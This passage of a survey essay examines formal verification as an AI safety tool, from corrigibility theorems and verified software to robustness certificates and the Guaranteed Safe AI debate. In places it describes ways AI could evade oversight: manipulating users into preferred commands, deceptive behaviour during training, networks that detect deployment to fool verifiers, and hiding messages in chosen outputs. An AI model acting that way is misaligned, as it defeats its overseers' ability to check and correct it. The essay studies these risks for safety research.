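4. having little impact on what else could be achieved in its surroundings
5. doing its task, with a limit on how much this can count

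The agent maximises a weighted sum, with weights far enough apart that a higher term always outweighs the lower ones. Suppose each term is either 0 or 1 and the weights are 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Disobeying lowers the sum by 16, and the other four terms together add at most 15, so no success at the task can make up for disobedience. This depends on violations having a minimum size. If an action lowers the first term by only 0.01, the sum falls by 0.16, and a modest gain on the task would outweigh that.

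Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a single round of the partially observable off-switch game of Garber and colleagues. In their file-deletion example, an assistant that puts deference first would always ask, and would get an average payoff of 1 when the best possible is 7/4. Giving up that benefit to the user for obedience is reasonable if the designers may have got the payoffs wrong.

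A further theorem covers tasks with many steps and agents that create other agents. It allows for imperfect learning and planning by bounding the probability of violating a safety property when each utility term has a mean-squared error of at most ε and the agent's plans are within ε of the best. A calculation cruder than the theorem shows why the result is a probability. Suppose a learned term has a mean-squared error of 0.0001, and an error of 0.1 would be enough to change the agent's choice. Errors that large can occur in at most 0.0001/0.1² = 1% of situations. Over 100 decisions, these chances add up to 100%, which guarantees nothing. Long tasks therefore need much smaller errors. The 1% also applies only to situations like those in which the error was measured, so it may not hold if the agent's own actions lead it somewhere unfamiliar.

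The corrigibility proof assumes that the agent has these five terms in this order, with errors of a known size. It doesn't cover an agent that an attacker has rewritten. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can always decide whether such an agent will ever violate corrigibility, although checks are feasible over a fixed, finite period.

Carey objected to the off-switch game because a shutdown button shouldn't depend on a correct reward function. That objection only partly applies here. A sign error in the task term would do limited damage, because the task has the lowest priority. A sign error in the deference term would be as bad as before, because the agent would put disobedience above everything else. The design leaves designers fewer things to get right, which is close to what Carey recommended, but they still have to get those few right.

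The weakest assumption is probably grounding adequacy. The error in a learned term, however small, is measured against a standard of deference or truthfulness that a person has to supply. An assistant could score perfectly on deference by gradually talking a user into giving the commands it prefers and then obeying all of them, a case much like Spizzirri's example of consent. The truthfulness term is meant to prevent this, but an assistant can mislead a user with only true statements. Whether the term prevents that too depends on how the designers define truthfulness, and the theorem takes their definition as given.

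## Whether the running system is the one proved safe

Nayebi's proofs concern an agent that always picks the action with the highest weighted sum of five terms. An assistant that people could use would be a large set of trained weights, run by several layers of software on a chip. Whether the proofs apply to that running system is a question of implementation correctness.

For ordinary programs, engineers make the idea precise with a relation called refinement. A program refines a specification if the specification allows everything the program can do. If the specification never lets two users edit the same record at once, neither does the program, so engineers can prove this property for a short specification and carry it over to a long program. Secrecy doesn't carry over so easily. If a specification allows a program to print any four-digit number, a program that always prints the user's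 PIN refines it. Proofs of secrecy therefore have to compare what an observer would see under different secrets.

### A verified kernel and a verified compiler

Conventional software is the most favourable case, because programmers can write it with a proof in mind. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues proved that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C do only what a specification of each kernel operation allows. The proof rules out whole classes of faults in that code, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Testing had found 16 defects in the C code, and work on the proof found another 144.

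Klein and colleagues listed what they assumed instead of proving:

- The compiler translates the C code correctly.
- About 600 lines of assembly code are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.
- The hardware works as its manual describes.

In 2013, Sewell, Myreen and Klein removed the first assumption for one family of processors by checking the compiler's output against the C code. The hardware assumption is harder to remove. Members of the project also proved that the kernel stops programs from reading one another's data, but that proof leaves out anything a program could learn from timing. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, which researchers published in 2018, used such timing effects to read secrets on common processors, without invalidating any step of the seL4 proofs.

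CompCert, the verified C compiler, comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program does. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. If two compilers disagreed, at least one was wrong. The researchers reported more than 325 bugs in three years, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid programs. CompCert's proof didn't cover its front end, the part that reads the source code, and errors there caused its wrong code. After the developers fixed these errors, about six CPU-years of testing found no more wrong code in the version then under development.

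Another CompCert fault came from the formal description of the processor. The compiler produced an instruction with −44,432 in a field that can only hold numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. The description omitted this limit, so the proof did not rule out the instruction. In this case the assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the instruction, so the user got an error message instead of a faulty program.

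### Bugs at the border

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for bugs in three verified distributed systems, in which several computers work together, for example to keep copies of the same database. Their *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017) reports 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or give users wrong results:

| Where the bugs were | Number |
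|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and other software | 11 |
| Specifications | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

In one of the systems, for instance, the proof held only if the network never delivered a message twice. The connecting code used a network protocol that can deliver duplicates, and a duplicate could make the data inconsistent. In another case, a tool reported that verification had succeeded when the underlying prover had crashed.

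Fonseca and colleagues also searched the verified protocols for bugs and found none. Together with the CompCert results, this is good evidence that proofs remove the kinds of bug they cover. Testers can therefore focus on the border between verified and unverified code. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for that border, which could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

The same pattern appears in software that AI agents have verified. *Formally Verified Code* (Bowne and Spindler, 2026) discusses lean-zip, a compression program whose proof AI agents wrote in Lean, the language whose checker accepted the bogus Fermat proof. In 105 million test runs, a tester using Anthropic's model Claude found two bugs, both outside the verified code. A proof about a design leaves more of the running system unverified. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a feature of the company's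 blockchain, Monad, where a proof of the design can miss bugs because the C++ implementation diverges from the formal model. The company therefore also verifies parts of the C++ code.

The guarantee also depends on the verification tools. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) gives a computer proof that took about 478,000 processor-hours. To save time, the proof uses compiled checking programs, and Lean accepts their results without passing each step through its kernel, the small core that normally checks every inference. Lean finds these programs by name and doesn't check that they were compiled from the definitions in the theorem. The researchers got Lean to accept a proof of a contradiction by using a toy checker compiled from an outdated definition. They rechecked 382 batches of the real calculation with a slower method that avoids the compiled library.

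People can reduce this risk but not remove it. Programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. But long use doesn't prove that a tool is sound. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers found new bugs in the Rust compiler, which programmers rely on to rule out memory errors, and in the Linux component that checks small programs before they run in the kernel.

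### Two results from autumn 2026

AI has made it much easier to prove things about real software. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a program-verification company, reported proofs for 239 entry points (functions that other software calls to use a library) in 123 open-source libraries. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report, describes the method. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it fails. Claude turned these tests into mathematical specifications and wrote proofs that the entry points would not crash under stated conditions. Rocq, a separate proof checker, then checked the proofs.

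The project found bugs that ordinary testing had missed for years. One of them, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Claude also repaired bugs and proved the repaired versions safe.

The proofs concern machine code for RISC-V processors, so they don't depend on a compiler being correct. They don't cover the same library compiled for an ordinary laptop, which is a different series of instructions. They also apply only to single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time. A server that handles many requests at once could still fail when two threads change the same memory. The proofs also use a mathematical model of Linux instead of Linux itself. A program proved never to crash can still return the wrong answer. For example, a decompressor could produce a corrupted file without reporting an error. Anthropic stressed that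 each guarantee is limited to the properties, inputs and assumptions in its proof.

On 10 November, Google DeepMind presented AlphaProof Code, a system in which human experts and AI agents verify software together. The company had used it on libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the proof applies to libsignal compiled for 64-bit Arm processors running Linux. It covers how two people set up a shared secret, and the later key changes that limit how many messages a thief can read with a stolen key. Lean checked about 6.5 million lines of proof. People have to trust about 26,000 other lines, which contain the specifications and the description of the machine.

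According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), the work took four weeks, and human experts reviewed every specification. The researchers also put two old bugs back into a separate copy of the code, and the system proved that both faulty versions were insecure. This test is useful because a specification so weak that any program satisfied it would have let the faulty versions pass, but it is much weaker evidence about kinds of attack the experts didn't think of.

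The proof assumes, without checking, that each of the lowest-level cryptographic routines does what a written contract describes. It doesn't cover the rest of the Signal app or every phone and configuration. ETV Bharat's claim that the proof reaches "the exact code running on devices" can only be true of devices that run the same compiled code. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* points out that the proof probably wouldn't detect code added to the app to copy people's messages.

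It still goes much further than a proof about the design. In *Automated formal analysis of Signal's Double Ratchet*, Cheval, Jacomme and Richards (2026) gave the first formal analysis of all the features of Signal's key-changing method, including messages that arrive out of order. They reported attacks and fixes as well as proofs of security. Earlier analyses had therefore left out some of what the protocol does, even if their proofs were sound.

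DeepMind's researchers concluded that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", and wrote that most of their effort went into specifications. Other results support this. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to find 21 known bugs by writing informal proofs that the code was correct. Help Net Security reports that it found eight when it had to work out what rule the code should follow, and all 21 when researchers told it the rule. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes AI agents that built verified security software. The proofs excluded many kinds of defect, but they missed an encoding error in one encryption scheme because the published standard existed only in prose, so the prover couldn't check the code against it. Test vectors (inputs with known correct outputs), trials with other software and human review caught the defects that the proofs missed.

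### What a robustness certificate guarantees

A neural network has no readable program text that explains what it does. Its behaviour depends on numerical weights, which training has adjusted. But the weights still define a mathematical function, and researchers can prove things about it. The most common result is a robustness certificate. For a network f, an input x₀ and a distance r, it guarantees that

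f(x) = f(x₀) for every x within distance r of x₀.

For images, the distance is often the largest change to any pixel value. If a network labels a photo "stop sign" and the label is certified at distance r, changing each pixel by up to r can't alter the label. The certificate doesn't guarantee that the label is right, since a network that labels every image "cat" is robust at any distance. It also doesn't cover another photo of the same sign at dusk, which would need its own certificate.

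A verifier can't try every x, since there are far too many. Instead it can use a sound over-approximation, a model that allows every behaviour the real system can show, and perhaps more. What is impossible in the model is then impossible in reality. Take a tiny network with one input x, between −1 and 1, that answers "stop sign" whenever its score is positive:

score = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) + 0.1

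ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The lowest possible score is 0.1, so the answer never changes. But if a verifier bounds each part separately, the first lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, which puts the score between −0.9 and 2.1. These bounds are correct, but they don't rule out a negative score, so the verifier can't issue a certificate.

The verifier can get a tighter bound by splitting the range at zero. When x is between −1 and 0, the second part is 0 and the score is at least 0.1. When x is between 0 and 1, the first part is at least 1 and the second at most 1, so the score is again at least 0.1. The verifier can therefore certify the network. In a larger network, every ReLU whose input might be positive or negative may need a split, so 30 of them could produce more than a billion cases.

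### When the computer rounds

These calculations use exact numbers, but a computer rounds at each step. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the numbers available near 100 million are 8 apart, so 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding 1 gives 1.

Jia and Rinard showed that such errors can break certificates in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021). They attacked a "complete" verifier, one that would settle every case correctly if its arithmetic were exact. They looked for images that the verifier could only just certify, then searched the certified region for a nearby image that the network would misclassify because of rounding. They found such images for ordinary trained networks. They also built special networks on which an incomplete verifier, which sometimes fails to reach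 an answer, wrongly certified robustness.

A verifier can be fixed to allow for its own rounding errors, so that its bounds are sure to contain the exact output, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this is not enough. They call a verifier theoretically sound if it correctly bounds the output that exact arithmetic would give, and practically sound if it correctly bounds what the deployed network computes, including rounding and any variation between runs.

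Suppose a network's designer uses the sum above as a hidden detector, adding 1,000 × (1 − sum) to the score for a wrong label. A verifier that subtracts first gets 1, the exact answer, so the detector adds nothing and the network passes. If the deployed computer adds first, it gets 0, so the wrong label gains 1,000 points and the network misclassifies every input.

Szász and colleagues built adversarial networks that detected features of the deployment environment, such as the order and precision of the calculations, and changed their behaviour accordingly. They tested several well-known verifiers on these networks, and all were vulnerable. They also argue that practical soundness is much harder to compute. Ten numbers can be added in pairs in more than 34 million ways, and graphics processors may change the order from one run to the next.

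The danger is much smaller for an honestly designed network. A standard limit on the rounding error of a sum holds for every order of addition. In the example the limit is about 24, so a cautious verifier would treat the detector's sum as anything from −23 to 25 and refuse to certify the network. For a sum of 1,000 terms whose absolute values total 100, the limit is only about 0.006. A verifier could therefore require a safety margin, although it would then reject some networks that really are robust. This problem grows with depth, because later layers can magnify earlier errors. Developers also need to verify the version they ship, because they often compress a network's weights to 8 or even 4 bits to save memory, which can change its output far more than these rounding errors do.

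### Which networks verifiers can handle

Verifiers do best on small networks whose inputs have a clear physical meaning. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified properties of ACAS Xu, a set of networks for an experimental system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes five inputs: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the two speeds. One property is that the network does not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and coming closer. This covers a range of situations, not just inputs close to one example, and it is close to what a pilot would want. Katz and colleagues also proved that checking properties like these is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast for every network.

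Verifiers can handle larger networks if the property is modest. The benchmarks in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, have ranged from ACAS Xu to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. For VGG-16, the task was to show that very small changes to an image don't change its label. Nobody knows how to write "the image contains a pedestrian" as a formula about pixels, so a verifier can't check whether a network recognises every pedestrian.

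Randomised smoothing reaches large networks by changing what it certifies. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to many copies of an image, classify each copy and take the most common label. If a fraction p of the noisy copies would get that label, and p is more than half, the majority vote is sure to stay the same within a distance of

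r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. When p is 84%, r is about equal to σ. The verifier estimates p from samples, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. It also applies to the majority vote and not to the original network, so a developer who skips the voting to save time loses the guarantee.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was both correct and certifiably robust to a total change of up to 0.5 on 49% of images. The total is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. A total change of 0.5, spread evenly over a typical 224 × 224 colour image, shifts each pixel value by about a third of one brightness level out of 256.

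Large language models are hard to certify partly because they have billions of weights or more. A certificate also requires a formula that separates acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones, and nobody has one for whether an answer is a lie. Changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a question, so there is no obvious distance between inputs within which the answer should stay the same.

### An ideal agent and a trained network

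Even with a perfect verifier, many theorems in alignment frameworks might not apply to a trained neural network, because they are about an agent that maximises a given objective. Developers can't write an objective directly into a network, so they train it by adjusting its weights to make behaviour that scored well more likely. The resulting network may score well in training without pursuing the objective.

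In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game, and rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "run to the right" had earned the same reward in training, so the researchers could not tell from the reward which one the agent had learned. A correct theorem about an agent that maximises the coin reward would not have applied to the agent they trained.

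The off-switch game has the same weakness. Its robot defers because it has compared the value of acting with the value of letting the human decide. Suppose developers train a network in simulated off-switch games where the human always presses a red button. The network could get a perfect score by learning to stop when it sees a red button, without representing the human's preferences. It might then ignore someone who simply asks it to stop. The theorem holds for ideal robots, but it gives no reason to expect this network to defer.

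*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a more worrying possibility. Training might produce a network that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, and this objective might differ from the one it was trained on. If such a network understood that it was being trained, it could behave well so that the developers would not change its objective. Developers should then expect high scores whether or not the network had the objective they wanted, so high scores would be poor evidence that it did.

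Some theorems guarantee that a training process leads to the best possible behaviour, but only under demanding conditions. In *Q-learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved that a simple learning method finds the true long-run value of every action. The agent must keep a table with a separate number for each action in each situation, try every action in every situation infinitely often, and shrink its corrections at a suitable rate. Such a table is practical for a small maze. An assistant that reads text would meet more situations than any table could hold, so its developers use a neural network instead, and the theorem no longer applies.

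The gap affects theorems about danger as well as theorems about safety. Alex Turner's power-seeking theorems, for example, are about optimal policies, so applying them to a trained network requires a further premise.

Nayebi's theorem for long tasks narrows the gap by allowing for small errors in learning and planning, but tests can underestimate those errors. In CoinRun, testing on levels like those in training would have shown almost no error.

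Other kinds of guarantee, such as the validation theorem of Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, don't depend on the network pursuing its training objective. Developers can also leave the network unverified and prove something about a separate program that checks its actions before they happen, as in Proof-Carrying Contracts, or monitors the system while it runs. That program is conventional software, for which proofs have worked best. But the code that passes the network's proposed actions to the checker is the sort of connecting code in which Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs. The proof about the checker also doesn't cover actions that can reach the outside world without passing through it.

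## The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

A program that approves or blocks an AI's actions can enforce a spending limit by keeping a running total. If the AI runs a power grid or designs molecules, the program also needs a description of how each action would affect the world. In 2024, seventeen researchers proposed a general architecture for systems of this kind, which they called Guaranteed Safe AI. Most of the dispute since then has been about whether anyone could produce such a description and know that it was good enough.

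### Three parts, graded by rigour

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes an architecture with three parts: a world model, a safety specification that defines which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier produces a guarantee, ideally a proof that others can check, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

One proposed example of Guaranteed Safe AI is a machine that makes DNA to order. The AI proposes a sequence, the world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the verifier checks whether the risk of harmful uses stays below a cautious limit. The AI can be a neural network that people can't interpret, because the machine makes only the sequences that the verifier approves.

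Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would give if someone built it, regardless of how feasible that is.

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none | 3: models of causes and probabilities that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Safety specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
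| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

The highest level for world models involves no description of the world, which suits specifications that concern only a program's outputs. For example, engineers can prove without a world model that a program never sends a message longer than 100 characters. They need a world model to prove that the program never harms anyone, because harm depends on the effects of its outputs. The strongest kind of world model, level 4, would come with a proof that it is a sound abstraction of the fundamental laws of physics.

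Strong guarantees require a verifier of at least level 8, which can measure after a finite time how much it has left uncovered. But the definition of a Guaranteed Safe system also allows an asymptotic guarantee, which becomes correct only as computation grows without limit. Such a guarantee has the same drawback as Bengio and colleagues' simpler theorem, which shows that some amount of data is enough but not how much.

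The definition also allows for a world model that is sometimes wrong. Suppose there is reason to believe that the model errs with probability at most ε at each step. If the system provably meets its specification for n steps in the model, it should do so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001, this bound is about 99% for 10 steps, 90% for 100 and 37% for 1,000. The proof does not establish the value of ε, which has to come from evidence about the world.

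### "The only path"

Two of the seventeen, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, had made bolder claims a year earlier about controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. In *Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) said they want chips that run only software carrying a proof of its own compliance, and DNA machines that "would not operate without a proof of safety". Breaking such a rule, they wrote, would be "provably physically impossible". In a talk that December, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) said he meant that the laws of physics would rule out the harm, not that a judge would find the case persuasive.

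Their argument that there is no alternative goes like this:

1. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms.
2. So if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it.
3. A sufficiently powerful AI may find that way, and a malicious one will use it.

The second step doesn't follow for physical systems. In the theorem, a "model" is any structure that satisfies the axioms, and the real world is at most one of these. Suppose the axioms say only that an incubator's heater adds between 0 and 5 degrees a minute, while the real heater never adds more than 2. An incubator at 42 degrees will then stay below 50 for the next three minutes, but nobody can prove this from the axioms, because they leave out the heater's actual limit. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that computers have finitely many states,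 but this helps only if the axioms describe the machine completely. Nobody has such axioms for a laboratory and the people in it. Even for a computer alone, the proof may exist but be far too long to write down.

They make more modest claims elsewhere in the same paper. They admit that some of the components don't exist yet. They also consider whether the work is premature while nobody can formalise "Don't harm humans", and answer that provable safety can achieve a lot with things that are easy to specify, such as cybersecurity.

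The 2024 paper is more careful. It makes guarantees relative to a world model, concedes that its approach "may not be the only route" to them, and recommends a portfolio that includes ordinary testing. Still, its abstract argues for "the necessity of this approach", so critics had grounds for reading it as a strong claim. In *Provably Safe AI*, Goldhaber and Omohundro describe the 2023 proposal as one strategy within the broader family, so an objection to one may not apply to the other.

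### A model that errs on the safe side

Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, has replied to the critics at length. She mainly argues that a world model only has to be a sound over-approximation, like the ones verifiers use for neural networks, and doesn't have to be exact.

The incubator shows how this works. Write x for the complete real state of the incubator and its surroundings, and a(x) for the model's description of it, which here is just the temperature. Let f(x) be the real state one minute later, and let g give the set of descriptions that the model allows next. The model is a sound over-approximation if, for every real state x,

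a(f(x)) ∈ g(a(x))

Soundness means that what actually happens is always among the outcomes the model allows. If the heater in the model adds between 0 and 2 degrees a minute, then g(42) is the set of all temperatures from 42 to 44. The actual next temperature must be in that range whatever the mains voltage, the weather or the position of the samples, none of which the model includes.

Suppose the thermometer reads 42 and is accurate to half a degree. The true temperature is then at most 42.5, so it will be at most 48.5 after three minutes of heating and at most 50.5 after four. If the specification forbids anything above 50, the verifier can use these upper bounds, without predicting the actual temperature, to approve three minutes of heating but not four.

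The same method works for people, up to a point. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a person as a set of possible behaviours and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. A delivery robot doesn't need to predict where a pedestrian will go if it can avoid everywhere she could go. But if the model lets her move at ten metres a second, the robot will hardly be able to move in a busy street. A limit of two metres a second lets the robot do its job, but the model is false if she runs. An over-approximation can therefore fail by including so many behaviours that the verifier rejects every useful action, or by omitting a behaviour that can happen.

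Ammann adds that a guarantee can be a limit on the probability that something goes wrong instead of a proof that nothing will, and that it can cover a short period, after which the system needs fresh approval. The calculation with ε shows why short periods help. She also notes that ARIA, the British research agency where Dalrymple worked, is paying through its Safeguarded AI programme for a modelling language that can express both probabilities and plain ranges. Engineers could use such a language to write down exactly what their model leaves open, but not to find out whether the heater stays within its range.

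### Dickson's five limitations

Andrew Dickson thought both papers promised proofs about the physical world, and he gave five reasons not to expect such proofs soon for the most important threats.

Dickson begins with Smith's point about the early-warning radar, that a proof concerns a model. His example is Perseverance, the rover that landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to search for every possible design error in a computer system that guided the landing. The result covered only the program, so it couldn't guarantee a safe landing or even rule out a short circuit in the lander's computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

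Ammann accepts that guarantees are about a model but replies that a sound model is enough. Omohundro argues that engineers can design programs and machines to be verifiable. He uses this to answer the common objection that no algorithm can verify every possible program, since engineers only have to verify the ones they build. This is a good reply for the incubator, where an engineer could fit a fuse that prevents the heater from adding more than 2 degrees a minute. It is less useful for Mars, because nobody designed the winds there.

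Dickson adds that such proofs would be so valuable that, if they were practical, someone would already be selling a drone that provably can't crash. Omohundro grants that the rarity of formal methods is some evidence that they are hard to use. He expects them to become more common as AI makes proofs easier to produce and attackers more capable.

The second limitation is complexity. Dickson argues that knowing how a new virus would affect people would require simulating the virus and a human body together, over years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell of 2 billion atoms. They picked a "minimal" cell because a human one would have been too hard. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells.

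His comparison assumes that the guarantee needs an exact prediction, and both defenders deny this. Ammann instead proposes a conservative test, which would pair each protein that the virus's genes encode with each protein on the surface of human cells and model whether any pair would let the virus in. If none would, the virus can't infect a human. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies. It needs far less computation than simulating a body, but it is sound only if it covers every way a virus can enter a cell. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, so a model that included only the proteins themselves would have missed one of the most common human infections. Dickson also mentions someone inserting harmful DNA directly into a cell, which a test of viral entry doesn't cover.

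Omohundro retreats further, saying that he and Tegmark never proposed to have a machine work out which DNA is safe. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. This proposal is much more reasonable and may well be achievable, but it differs from the 2023 paper, in which the AI would have to show that its designs were "provably safe for humans". In the newer version, the board judges which sequences are harmless, and no theorem supports that judgement.

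Another critic raised a difficulty that arises even when only software is involved. Suppose an AI's program sends a series of ordinary-looking requests to a distant database server and they trigger an unknown bug there. Proving that the program will never do this would require a model of every system it might touch. Proving that the server can withstand any requests is far easier, because its owners have its code. Omohundro says he is working on the second task, protecting infrastructure from AI. The distinction matters for the whole dispute because proving that an AI does no harm anywhere requires a model of everything it could affect, not just of one system and the ways to attack it.

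Dickson's third limitation is that even a perfect simulator requires measurements of the starting state. He cites a Google project that mapped one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map took up 1.4 petabytes, and people had checked only a few hundred of its roughly 50,000 cells. Ammann replies that a model made of ranges doesn't need complete data. She is right about the incubator, where one thermometer reading was enough. But every unmeasured quantity needs a range wide enough to include its true value. A model of a human body would have a great many such quantities, and the resulting limit on harm could easily be too loose for anything to be approved.

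### Cheaper proofs and unfamiliar machines

The fourth limitation was that AI would not help enough until it was too late. Dickson thought that AI would get better at finding proofs, but saw little sign that it would soon write good world models or gather the data for them. Tegmark and Omohundro had themselves raised a similar worry, that an AI able to turn all its own knowledge into readable code might already have to be an AGI.

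Progress on proofs has been fast. Tegmark (2025) reported in *Provably Safe AI* that the success rate of automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. When an AI had to write the program as well as the proof, it succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language made for verification, but only 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Lummis (2026) still warned in *GSAI Seminar March 2026*, an invitation to a talk on the subject, that the methods behind AI's best mathematical proofs don't carry over directly to software. The autumn 2026 results on open-source libraries and Signal's encryption went well beyond what Dickson seems to have expected.

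They also support the other half of his argument, because Google DeepMind's researchers put most of their effort into specifications, and both projects were about software, where the world model can be small. Ammann expects AI assistants to help people write world models too, by suggesting parts and finding counterexamples, much as they already help programmers. She doesn't want to automate the work completely, because an AI that wrote the model used to judge it could build in its own mistakes or aims. Tegmark conjectures that as networks become more intelligent, people will be able to extract a larger fraction of what the networks have learned as verified code. If he is right, more capable AI might be easier to control.

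The fifth limitation is that a proof about a machine doesn't establish that a particular physical machine matches the one described in the proof. Anyone can recheck a mathematical proof, but a laboratory that buys a DNA machine with a certificate would also have to confirm that its circuits match the design and that nobody added a back door. Users of an online chatbot can't inspect any of this. Dickson concludes that such guarantees would need continual, intrusive inspections.

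Ammann suggests that cryptographic signatures could tie a certificate to a particular system, but admits that people would still have to trust the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro recognize how hard that is, and describe an attack in which a capacitor hidden in a chip gains a little charge each time a rare instruction runs, until it opens a back door. Their proposed remedies include protected factories and devices that erase their secret keys when they detect tampering. They list proving that a device detects "*every* physically possible attack" as a challenge for future research. For now Dickson's objection stands, although it applies to any claim about hardware, including one based on tests.

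### Closed domains and open ones

Zac Hatfield-Dodds's criticism is harder for the programme to dismiss, because he likes formal methods. He maintains Hypothesis, a tool that about a million programmers use to test whether their code has the properties they want. He attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape and declined an offer to co-author it.

The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes three objections. The first is that nobody can usefully verify the billions of numbers inside a large AI model. This is true, but it mostly doesn't apply to Guaranteed Safe AI, which verifies the model's output, not the model itself. When someone else argued that bounds on a large network's behaviour would be too wide to be useful, Omohundro agreed that bounding such networks might not be fruitful. He would instead have the AI write a simple program for the task and a proof that the program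 is safe.

Second, the architecture only shifts the problem, since someone must still show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. This is an advantage, but the assumptions can still be false.

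Third, AI that acts freely would outcompete AI that only writes verified tools, and a tool that recommends the best action becomes an agent as soon as someone connects it to a robot and runs it in a loop. Omohundro replies that people can solve any problem with an AI that accepts formal problems and returns solutions with proofs. But such an AI can only take problems that someone can state formally, and neither side has estimated how much valuable work those problems include.

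In a later exchange with Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains to argue that the programme is feasible, but to the need for guarantees about powerful AI in general to argue that it is important. He acknowledged that the two arguments often come from different advocates. The examples in the 2024 paper support his complaint. They begin with translating a program from one language to another, which is feasible, and end with an AI that would propose ways to engineer the climate and verify that they don't damage the ecosystem.

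Ammann's version is narrower. She says Guaranteed Safe AI doesn't promise "100% safety" or try to solve alignment. She also thinks it is unsuited to chatbots, because language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. She recommends it for electrical grids, supply chains and parts of research, and hopes that one way of working could produce many such applications. This narrower scope makes the programme more believable, but even if it succeeded, it would not cover the kind of AI most people use. The argument that society needs guarantees for generally capable AI therefore no longer supports this programme in particular. Securing power stations and software is reason enough to pursue it, and a defender would do better to rely on that argument.

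One part of her reply does concern very capable AI, including systems that might be able to manipulate anyone who talks to them. A critic asked how anyone could over-approximate human psychology, and her design tries to avoid the need by limiting what the AI can convey. If the verifier checks that an answer is the only correct one, the AI can only give it or refuse, which conveys one bit of information. If eight answers would be accepted, the choice among them could carry three bits of a hidden message. This ingenious design suits questions with a short, definite answer. It suits long programs less well, because almost any specification allows an enormous number of correct programs, and the AI could hide a much longer message in its choice among them.

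### A bet on a lock

Goldhaber and Omohundro list projects that could show what the approach can do, and one is a mechanical lock that provably can't be picked. Hatfield-Dodds called it a "beautifully compact crux" and offered to bet against it. Ben Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against $10,000. They agreed on these terms:

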